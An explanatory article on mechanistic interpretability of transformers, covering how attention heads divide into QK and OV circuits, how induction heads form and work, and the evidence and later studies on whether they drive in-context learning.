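The query and key matrices also act only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. This is why a head divides into a QK circuit and an OV circuit. The two circuits share no weights, so a head can select tokens by one property and copy another.

The attention softmax is the only nonlinear step left. If researchers run the model once, record every head's attention pattern and hold those patterns fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. Researchers can then study what each head copies separately from where it attends.

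The linear stream also creates what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. If one component writes its result along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a later one reads along (1, 0), the connection between them has a strength of 0.6, as though a single weight joined them. Multiplying the output matrix of any layer by the input matrix of any later one gives all the connections between those two layers. These connections are more informative than the stream's individual coordinates, which have no special meaning. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change the coordinates but not the model's answers or the virtual weights.

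### No layers: pairs of words

A transformer with no layers consists only of the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U:

logits = W_U W_E t

where t is a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The model has no way to move information between positions, so it can use only the current token to predict the next one. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which are the frequencies with which one token follows another. "Barack", for instance, should give a high score to "Obama". This also shows that W_U should not simply undo W_E, because the model would then predict that every token repeats.

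The same product appears in the equations of every larger transformer as the direct path from input to output. It tends to represent the bigrams that the rest of the model does not already predict.

### One layer: skip-trigrams

With one attention layer, the stream holds the embedding plus the heads' outputs. Multiplying this sum by W_U gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) tⱼ

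where h now labels the heads. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a model built from successive layers into a sum of separate paths from token to logit. One path is the direct one, and each head adds another.

For each head, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. W_U W_OV W_E shows how attending to a given token changes each logit. Together they describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B raise the logit of C. These patterns are called skip-trigrams because any number of tokens may come between A and B. The weights contain many of them, including "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which begins to spell Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament.

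Most heads in the one-layer models devoted much of their capacity to copying. They raised the score of the token they attended to, and attended mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some handled words that the tokeniser splits only when they lack a leading space. For example, " Ralph" is one token, but "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph". Such a head attends from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph".

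A head stores its skip-trigrams in two tables, one for the earlier token A and the current token B, and the other for A and the predicted token C. It has no table for all three tokens, which forces errors. The team's example uses the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head gives "keep" 0.8 of its attention when the current token is "in" and 0.6 when it is "at", and that full attention to "keep" adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay". The head then also adds 1.6 to the logit of "bay" after "in" and 1.8 to that of "mind" after "at".

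| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| at | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The head correctly makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but it also has to make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. A second head could separate the phrases, but it would then not learn something else. The team often saw such errors in the expanded weights. The errors are trivial in themselves, but they were an early case of researchers using a model's weights to explain its mistakes.

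### Are the tables enough?

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer models as collections of bigrams and skip-trigrams that researchers could read directly from the weights. This description is only approximate because a head's attention shares must add up to 1, so each token's share also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose "keep" has a score of 3 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The share for "keep" is e³/(e³ + 9), or 0.69. Replacing one of the nine with a token that scores 6 lowers that share to 0.05, although the entries read from the weights for "keep" have not changed.

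Each token's share of a head's attention depends on all the available tokens, so a head can switch off its skip-trigrams in some kinds of text by attending strongly to a token that is common there and copying nothing from it. The tables contain the scores that make this possible, but to spot it a reader would also need to know which tokens tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues mention the dependence on other tokens in passing, but their skip-trigram description leaves it out.

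Size is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, although a typical head's W_O and W_V contain only about 98,000 numbers in total. The team compared its understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because they knew how the model worked but couldn't hold all of it in mind.

### A test for copying

The team used eigenvalues to summarise these tables. If a matrix M multiplies a list of numbers v by a constant, so that Mv = λv, then λ is an eigenvalue of M. When M is a head's OV circuit and λ is positive, v describes a mixture of tokens that raises its own score when the head attends to it. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a head that copies each token has a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both eigenvalues are 1. A head that predicts the other token has a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and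 its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Random matrices have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did significant copying, which agreed with what the team saw in the tables. The test can be wrong about individual tokens. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

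### Two layers: heads that build on other heads

A second layer can use what the first has written to the residual stream, so the path expansion resembles (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, where a and b stand for the two layers. If each layer has 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through one head in each layer.

A second-layer head can make use of a first-layer head's output in three ways:

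- **Query composition:** the output changes the query, and so what the later head matches against.
- **Key composition:** the output changes the keys, and so which positions match.
- **Value composition:** the output becomes part of what the later head copies.

Value composition accounts for the 144 two-head paths. The team calls each pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like one additional head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together fetch information from two tokens back. Query and key composition change the attention shares, so they can produce attention patterns that no head could produce alone.

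To measure key composition between two heads, the team multiplied the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices:

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the earlier head writes only to directions that don't affect the later head's keys, the result is 0. The team also subtracted the value expected for random matrices.

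In the two-layer model that the team studied in detail, most heads composed little and behaved like additional skip-trigram heads. The exceptions were a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and several second-layer heads that used its output in their keys. The second-layer heads, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences.

The previous-token head first adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head then compares the current token with these records rather than with the tokens themselves. When the current token is A, the matching record is at the position just after an earlier A, so the induction head attends to that position and copies the token there.

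### An induction head in numbers

A model with a vocabulary of A, B, C and D is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its residual stream has 12 entries:

- Entries 1 to 4 hold the token at the current position. A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on.
- Entries 5 to 8 are for a record of the previous token.
- Entries 9 to 12 are for the prediction, and W_U reads the logits from them. The direct path therefore contributes nothing, which keeps the example simple.

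The first-layer head gives all its attention to the previous position and copies entries 1 to 4 from there into entries 5 to 8. The second-layer head's query is entries 1 to 4 of the current position, and its key at each position is 5 times entries 5 to 8. The score is therefore 5 where the recorded token matches the current one and 0 elsewhere. The head's OV circuit multiplies entries 1 to 4 of the positions it attends to by 5 and adds the result to entries 9 to 12.

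The text is D A B C A, and the model has to predict the next token at the second A.

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

At position 1 there is no earlier token, so the first head can only attend to D. Since e⁵ is about 148.4 and e⁰ is 1, the share for position 3 is 148.4/(148.4 + 4), or 0.974. The logit of each token is 5 times the total share of the positions where it occurs, so B gets 4.87, A gets 0.07, and C and D get 0.03 each. A final softmax gives B a probability of 0.976.

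The table below compares this with two altered versions of the model. In one, the first head's output is set to zero. In the other, a single head works alone and compares the current token directly with the earlier tokens.

| Next token | Probability with both heads | With the first head removed | With a single head matching tokens directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008 | 0.475 | 0.979 |
| B | 0.976 | 0.175 | 0.007 |
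| C | 0.008 | 0.175 | 0.007 |
| D | 0.008 | 0.175 | 0.007 |

Without the first head, every score is 0, so the second head spreads its attention evenly and favours A only because A occurs twice. The single head attends to the As, but it should attend to the token after the earlier A.

These weights are not specific to A or B. The same model would continue C B D A B with D, with the same probability. Unlike a skip-trigram head, it does not need to have learned in training that D often follows B. If A had occurred twice before, followed once by B and once by C, the model's head would divide its attention equally between B and C, because this simple version does not weight recent matches more heavily.

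### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position. The attention score for B at position 3 is the same whether the token before it is A or C, so no single head can use the fact that B follows A to select it. Several heads together might still overcome this limit in short texts.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that such workarounds become expensive as texts get longer. In their version of the task, the correct output is the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current one. A one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision can do this for every text of n tokens only if

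hmp ≥ (n − 1)/2C

for some constant C. The required size therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and dimensions can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of n. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the one-layer bound by a thousand but only doubles the precision that two layers need.

In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each know half of the text e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?. Alice knows the fs, which are arbitrary 0s and 1s. Bob knows the es, which are all 0 except for one question mark. The text ends with a question mark, so the correct prediction is the f that follows Bob's question mark. A one-layer head computes a weighted average over the text, so Alice can compute her half of the sums and send them to Bob. If the model is always right, Bob can use these sums to recover the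 f he needs. But Alice doesn't know which f that is, so her message must contain enough information to recover all k of them, and the size of the model limits the message's length. A second layer avoids this problem because the first layer can combine each e with its f before the second computes its average.

The theorem does not by itself explain the small models of 2021, because the bound probably allows a one-layer solution at their size. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, hmp is about 147,000, while those models had a context of at most 2,048 tokens. Evidence that ordinary training fails to find a one-layer solution comes from experiments. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier work by Alberto Bietti and others, who found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on the task but managed it with two layers. *Attention with Markov* reports a similar difference for sequences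 in which each token depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads and used them to estimate the transition probabilities from the input sequence. Single-layer models could only memorise the probabilities, and often got stuck predicting each token's overall frequency.

### How well the weights supported the account

Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others does not help predict these sequences, and the models had never trained on such text. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token.

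The mechanism also implies that an induction head's OV circuit should copy, and that the part of its QK circuit that passes through the previous-token head should match each token with itself. In the four-token example, both matrices are 5 times the identity matrix, so all their eigenvalues are 5. In the real model, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head, which set these heads apart from the rest. The team had first picked out the heads for their large amount of key composition, and it considered whether this made the test circular. The test could still have failed, because a matrix can be large without having positive eigenvalues.

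A further experiment measured how much the longer paths contributed. It used several runs of the model, all with the attention shares fixed at their original values:

1. In the first of these runs, the team saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream. The resulting loss reflects the direct path alone.
2. In the next, they added the outputs saved from the previous run, and saved the new ones. The loss now includes paths through one head.
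3. Repeating the step includes paths through two heads.

The differences in loss between runs show how much paths of each length contribute. Paths through two heads made little difference, and among the single heads, those in the second layer were the most worth studying. The experiment rules out an important role for value composition in this model. It doesn't test key composition, because the fixed attention shares already include its effects.

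The team later found an error in its measurements of composition. Its software reordered the matrices as a shortcut, which is valid for calculating a product's eigenvalues but not its size. After the correction, key composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism stands, but it was more complicated in this model than first described.

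Later work has found the same two-step arrangement in other settings. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trains two-layer models on an artificial matching task. Heads in the first layer became previous-token heads, and heads in the second became induction heads, at the same time as the loss fell. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. A blank contains no token to match, so a first-layer head has to supply the query with a neighbouring token, and it also supplies the keys. These models therefore use both query and key composition. The paper also measures how well one induction head copies. Across the full vocabulary, the attended token received the highest score for only about one token in five.

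In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested whether an AI model could do this kind of analysis. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small character-level transformers with MLP layers, but left out the embedding and unembedding. Claude could calculate with the weights but not run the networks. In all 15 attempts, it multiplied out QK and OV circuits without being told to, looked for key composition, and named the head that had the highest induction score when Kundu ran the full model. It often named heads with low scores too. In one model, it missed the strongest previous-token head every time, after assuming that such heads occur only in the first layer.

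Claude presumably knew the 2021 framework from its training data, so it did not discover the method independently. The result does show that an induction head's signature in the weights matches the head's behaviour, even in models with MLPs. Claude answered "English" every time Kundu asked for the training language, although one model had learned Python code and another romanised Japanese.

### The missing two-thirds

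MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called their own lack of progress on these layers a major weakness. They expected their method to explain less than the remaining third of the parameters, because many attention heads exchange information with MLPs.

Path expansion does reach the edge of an MLP. In a one-layer model, if W_I is the matrix that feeds the neurons, the input to the neurons at position i is

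W_I W_E tᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ A^h_ij (W_I W_OV^h W_E) tⱼ

One product of the weight matrices shows which tokens excite each neuron, either directly or through an attention head, and another gives each neuron's effect on the logits. These equations can't be used to determine what a neuron represents, and most of the neurons the team examined were hard to interpret, probably because of superposition. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through a model and often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

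A more recent method divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, including its MLPs. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads from one direction and writes to another. Training favours a decomposition in which any given input needs only a few parts. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the others are removed, even if an adversary chooses which ones to remove and by how much. Many of the parts had a recognisable role. Bushnaq and colleagues used them to trace how the model chooses between gendered pronouns and closes brackets, and edited weights by hand to change its predictions about emotions.

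The parts in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, even for attending to the previous token. In the two-layer model of 2021, a single head did most of this attending, and the explanation of induction heads started from that head. Someone who searched a larger model for one such head could miss part of the mechanism.

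## What was the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning?

Elhage and colleagues had explained induction heads from the weights only in small models without MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, examines what these heads do in large language models. The researchers could not read those models' weights in the same way, so they gathered indirect evidence by watching heads form during training, changing the architecture and removing heads. They compare this to how neuroscientists learn about part of a brain from its development and from patients with injuries to it.

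"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. It suggests that the heads match loosely in large models, so a head that has read A* followed by B* would respond to A by predicting B, where A* and B* resemble A and B but need not be the same tokens. The hypothesis is ambitious because it is much harder to show that induction heads account for most in-context learning than to show that they contribute to it.

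### Two meanings of in-context learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt. Their prompts to the language model GPT-3 typically contained 10 to 100 solved examples, such as English sentences with French translations, followed by an unsolved one. The model's weights did not change, so anything it learned about the task came from the prompt. The usual measure of this learning is the share of correct answers.

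The other approach, from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is to measure how the loss falls as a model reads further into a text. Olsson and colleagues chose it because it covers every use of context and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledge that it cannot isolate particular abilities. For example, a model could become much better at predicting the names in a novel without being able to learn translation from ten examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) later found that different heads matter most for the two measures.

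Olsson and colleagues summarised the fall in loss with an in-context learning score:

score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

They averaged each loss over 10,000 texts. The score is negative when the model predicts later tokens better, but they usually quote its size without the minus sign. It is measured in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A score of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at token 500 as at token 50. By token 50, a model can usually tell what language and kind of document it is reading, so the score mostly leaves out the early gain from working that out.

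### Identifying the heads by what they do

The team also needed a definition of induction heads that did not rely on reading weights. They defined one as a head that does two things when the model reads a random sequence of tokens more than once:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

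To score prefix matching, the team repeated 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of attention that went to the expected positions. They used random tokens to rule out heads that merely attend to plausible continuations. In small models without MLPs, the scores for prefix matching and copying agreed well with measures calculated from the weights.

Heads that fit a definition based on behaviour can use different internal mechanisms. In GPT-2, for example, the team saw evidence of induction heads that find the position of the current token's earlier copy and move one place forward, instead of relying on a previous-token head.

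The study covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The small models have one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the full-scale models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team graded each of its six arguments, and the table shows the grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Large models |
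|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together during training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A change to the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No data |
| The same heads also handle translation and abstract patterns | No grade | Plausibility |
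| The heads' mechanism should produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | No grade |
| Large models resemble small ones | No grade | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large models. For small models with MLPs, it rates the causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong, and the evidence that they account for most of it as medium.

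### The phase change

In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly early in training. It was below 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. (In its notes on the small models, the team puts the change earlier, at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens.) Before the change, the loss largely stopped improving around token 50 of a text, whereas afterwards it kept falling beyond that point in the text.

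Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump where the loss briefly fell faster. Olsson and colleagues called the whole event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The curve averages the loss over so many tokens that a new skill such as arithmetic wouldn't show up, so the bump suggests that the model's predictions changed widely. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

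To see which predictions changed, the team compared a model's losses on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model splits " The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". The phrase occurs several times, and the model became much better at predicting "leys" because it could copy the token from an earlier occurrence. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the model now predicted that the name would start with "D".

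The mistake over "Mrs Potter" is more informative than the success with "leys", because a head that continues earlier sequences should make exactly this mistake, whereas almost any improvement in the use of context might help with a repeated name. The passage is only one example, which the team presents as an illustration.

They also looked for an outside cause of the change. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same change. In the small models, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, rose until 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the estimated window for the change. But one-layer models trained on the same schedule had no phase change, so the schedule alone cannot explain it.

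Even so, induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because something else causes both. The team's main worry was that the phase change might be when a model learns to compose its layers, so that later heads can use what earlier heads write to the residual stream. Induction heads need this ability, but other mechanisms for using context may need it too. In that case, induction heads would appear at the same time as in-context learning without producing most of it.

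The timing is also less precise for large models. The team saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one, so two changes could look simultaneous even if one came well before the other. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a 2026 study of models with about a billion parameters, found that induction heads formed gradually in the models trained on one dataset.

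### Giving one layer the missing ingredient

A stronger test is to change when induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning moves with them. An ordinary one-layer model cannot look for "the token after A", because its keys contain nothing about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle by mixing each key with the previous one, which they called a smeared key:

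k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j and k′ⱼ is the new one. Each head learns its own number α, and the function σ converts it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key because nothing comes before it.

The earlier invented example, where the text was D A B C A and the model had to predict B, illustrates the effect. Suppose a single head compares the current token with the keys and gives a perfect match a score of 5. The table shows the head's attention at the second A.

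| σ(α) | Share of attention on B | Combined share on the two As |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 0.003 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.632 |
| Close to 0 | 0.974 | 0.013 |

As σ(α) approaches 0, the key at B becomes the key for A, and the head attends to B as the two-layer induction head did. The head can then copy B with its ordinary OV circuit.

If induction heads drive in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and a two-layer model might do so earlier than usual. Both predictions were correct. The one-layer result also helps with the confound. A one-layer model has no layers to compose, so learning to compose layers isn't necessary for the jump in the score.

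The experiment is less informative about ordinary deep models, which acquire induction heads by composing layers and may acquire other useful mechanisms at the same time. Smeared keys also let a head respond to a pair of neighbouring tokens, which could help it in other ways. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

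Induction heads may also explain an earlier puzzle. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of transformers followed a single trend as the models grew, except in models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. One-layer models may depart from the trend because they lack induction heads. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, later applied a similar idea in a design that mixes in the previous token's value as well as its key. They report better performance or faster training in models with more than 10 billion parameters.

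### Removing the heads

The ablations are the most direct evidence. For each ablation, the team ran a model and recorded every attention share, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the shares fixed at their recorded values. Like the 2021 experiment with fixed shares, this method does not measure a head's influence on where later heads attend, so it would largely miss the contribution of a previous-token head.

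A model without MLPs can use earlier text only through its attention heads, whose contributions to the logits are nearly additive. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning in these models from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

They also tested whether removing a head reversed the phase change token by token. For each of 10,000 tokens, they measured how much the loss had changed during the phase change and how much it changed when they removed the head. Then they multiplied the two changes and added up the products across all tokens.

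Suppose the phase change lowered the loss on "leys" by 2 and raised the loss on "Potter" by 1, and removing a head raised the loss on "leys" by 1.5 and lowered the loss on "Potter" by 0.5. The total is (−2 × 1.5) + (1 × −0.5) = −3.5. The team also rescaled the phase-change values, which does not affect the sign. A negative total means that removing the head undoes the phase change, and induction heads gave negative totals. This test is better evidence than the *Harry Potter* passage because it covers thousands of tokens that nobody picked by hand.

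Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. According to the team, a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. This would raise the score even though the model gets worse.

Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head may disrupt an MLP neuron by shifting its usual input, even if the head had no meaningful role. Or an MLP may use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. A few results also remained unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. In the six-layer model without MLPs, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing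 the phase change.

The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models, so the strongest kind of evidence is missing for the models that the hypothesis is mainly about. A larger model has more heads to remove, and testing each one takes more compute. The team estimated that the total compute grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters would take about ten thousand times as much compute to test.

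### Heads that do more than copy

In large models, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads with more sophisticated behaviour, and they describe three in their 13-billion-parameter model. The prefix-matching score is a share of attention. The copying score runs from −1, when a head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the attended token.

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
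|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The team gave the translation head the same sentence in English, French and German. At each word of a later version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, and its attention jumped back and forth where the word order differed. The head didn't always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, perhaps because later layers have to process its output first. Its copying score is also low, so it is not a very clear example of an induction head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues attributed word-level translation to separate heads that copy whole words or concepts.

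The team invented a labelling task to test the pattern-matching head. A month followed by an animal had the label 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. The prompt contained many labelled pairs in random order. When the model had to label "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which belongs to the same category, rather than "grey bird", which shares a word with it. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct places, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

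This is a few-shot task, so it connects induction heads to the kind of in-context learning that Brown and colleagues studied. But the team chose the examples because they were striking, so although they show that some induction heads can do more than copy, they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

### From the mechanism to large models

The way induction heads work gives a reason to expect them to contribute to in-context learning. An induction head searches the context for similar cases and copies what came next. Longer text gives it more cases to draw on, so its predictions should improve. If earlier layers represent an English word and its French translation in similar ways, the same matching process could find translations. Olsson and colleagues could not confirm this in large models because they were unable to reverse-engineer heads that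 work together with MLPs.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the only obvious alternative explanation for in-context learning is ordinary copying heads. One-layer models also have copying heads, yet gain little in-context learning. This supports the induction-head hypothesis for very small models, but larger ones may contain other possible causes that nobody has identified.

Anthropic published a check by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research alongside the study. Redwood had also found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs, and replaced the heads' attention with simple rules. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. Making the induction head attend only to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and including two-token matches added another 10%. The basic account therefore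 covers most of what the induction head does, but even in a tiny model, about a quarter of its effect comes from something more complicated.

The last argument is that large models look much like small ones. Every model with more than one layer went through the phase change, formed induction heads and ended with an in-context learning score of about 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues would expect a change in mechanism as models grow to appear in at least one of their measurements, and it appeared in none.

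The in-context learning score, which is the drop in loss from token 50 to token 500, may not show whether large models learn better from context than small ones. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 3.0 to 2.6. Both score 0.4, although the large model predicts both tokens better. In the models actually studied, most of the large models' advantage appeared within the first ten tokens of a text. Some of that advantage may come from knowing more about the world, and some from making better use of those few tokens, which the score does not measure. The mechanism could also change during training while the score stays constant, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling and further improvement probably becomes harder.

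In small models without MLPs, induction heads formed in the last layer, but in the two largest models most formed in the first half of the network. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers had a few heads that matched prefixes but lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

The alternative explanation that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling follows from the confound about composing layers. Large models have more heads and can compose them in ways that small models cannot. If all these kinds of composition form during the phase change, above some size they could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and the curves for the score, the loss and the induction heads could still look the same.

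## Has the claim about induction heads held up?

The hypothesis in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* combines four claims, and the later evidence is different for each:

- Language models in general contain induction heads.
- The heads work by the two-step mechanism that Elhage and colleagues read from the weights.
- They form suddenly during training.
- They account for most in-context learning.

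### Do other models have them?

Most later studies identify induction heads by their prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports scores of up to 0.98 in Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, where about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more.

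Induction heads also occur in models that handle more than text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) examines SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text. Half of the 50 heads that scored highest on speech were also among the top 50 for text.

Which heads become induction heads seems to depend on chance. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model three times from the same starting attention and MLP weights, varying only the embeddings, the tokeniser and the order of the data. Induction heads formed every time, but no head became an induction head in more than one run.

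Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that these scores measure behaviour rather than mechanism. The largest model in these studies has 20 billion parameters, so the evidence about the strongest models of 2026 is indirect.

### Is the two-head mechanism right?

In 2022, Redwood Research tested the mechanism using the method it set out in *Causal Scrubbing*. The method treats an explanation as a claim about which activations matter and what information they carry. Researchers replace the activations that shouldn't matter under the explanation with those the network computes for a different input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before, so the share of its performance that remains measures how much the explanation captures.

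Redwood's detailed write-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, covers two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The team tested them on tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads received an unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

In the simple account, an induction head's queries depend only on the current token, its values only on the token it attends to, and its keys only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. The team tested each claim separately and then all three together.

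| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also letting queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treating three first-layer heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Modest errors in each part can therefore compound into a poor explanation of the whole.

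The largest error was in the queries. Three first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attends to every "Democratic" so far. Mixing identical tokens gives the same result as attending to one of them, but it still changes the vector at the current position, and the induction heads rely on the changed vector. The improvement from adding more tokens also suggests that the heads match short phrases as well as single tokens. When Redwood asked some of the original researchers to guess how much the simple account would recover, their answers were roughly right.

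Redwood researchers later refined the explanation again with path patching, a related method for testing which routes through a network matter (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023, *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*).

The circuit may also involve many more than two heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model without MLPs on a matching game. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to supply its label. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. The strongest head achieved 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, so the heads were largely redundant. The first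 layer had three previous-token heads, which fed the induction heads in overlapping combinations rather than in pairs.

Fittschen and colleagues ran the most demanding test, which is similar to rebuilding the curve detectors by hand. They trained a model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokeniser, embeddings and unembedding, and trained it on new English text. It learned much faster than a model with random weights. To find out which parts were responsible, they copied some into a random model and, separately, reset the same parts in the trained one. The table shows how much of the advantage each model had after 30 million words of new text.

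| Parts | Copied into a random model | Reset in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
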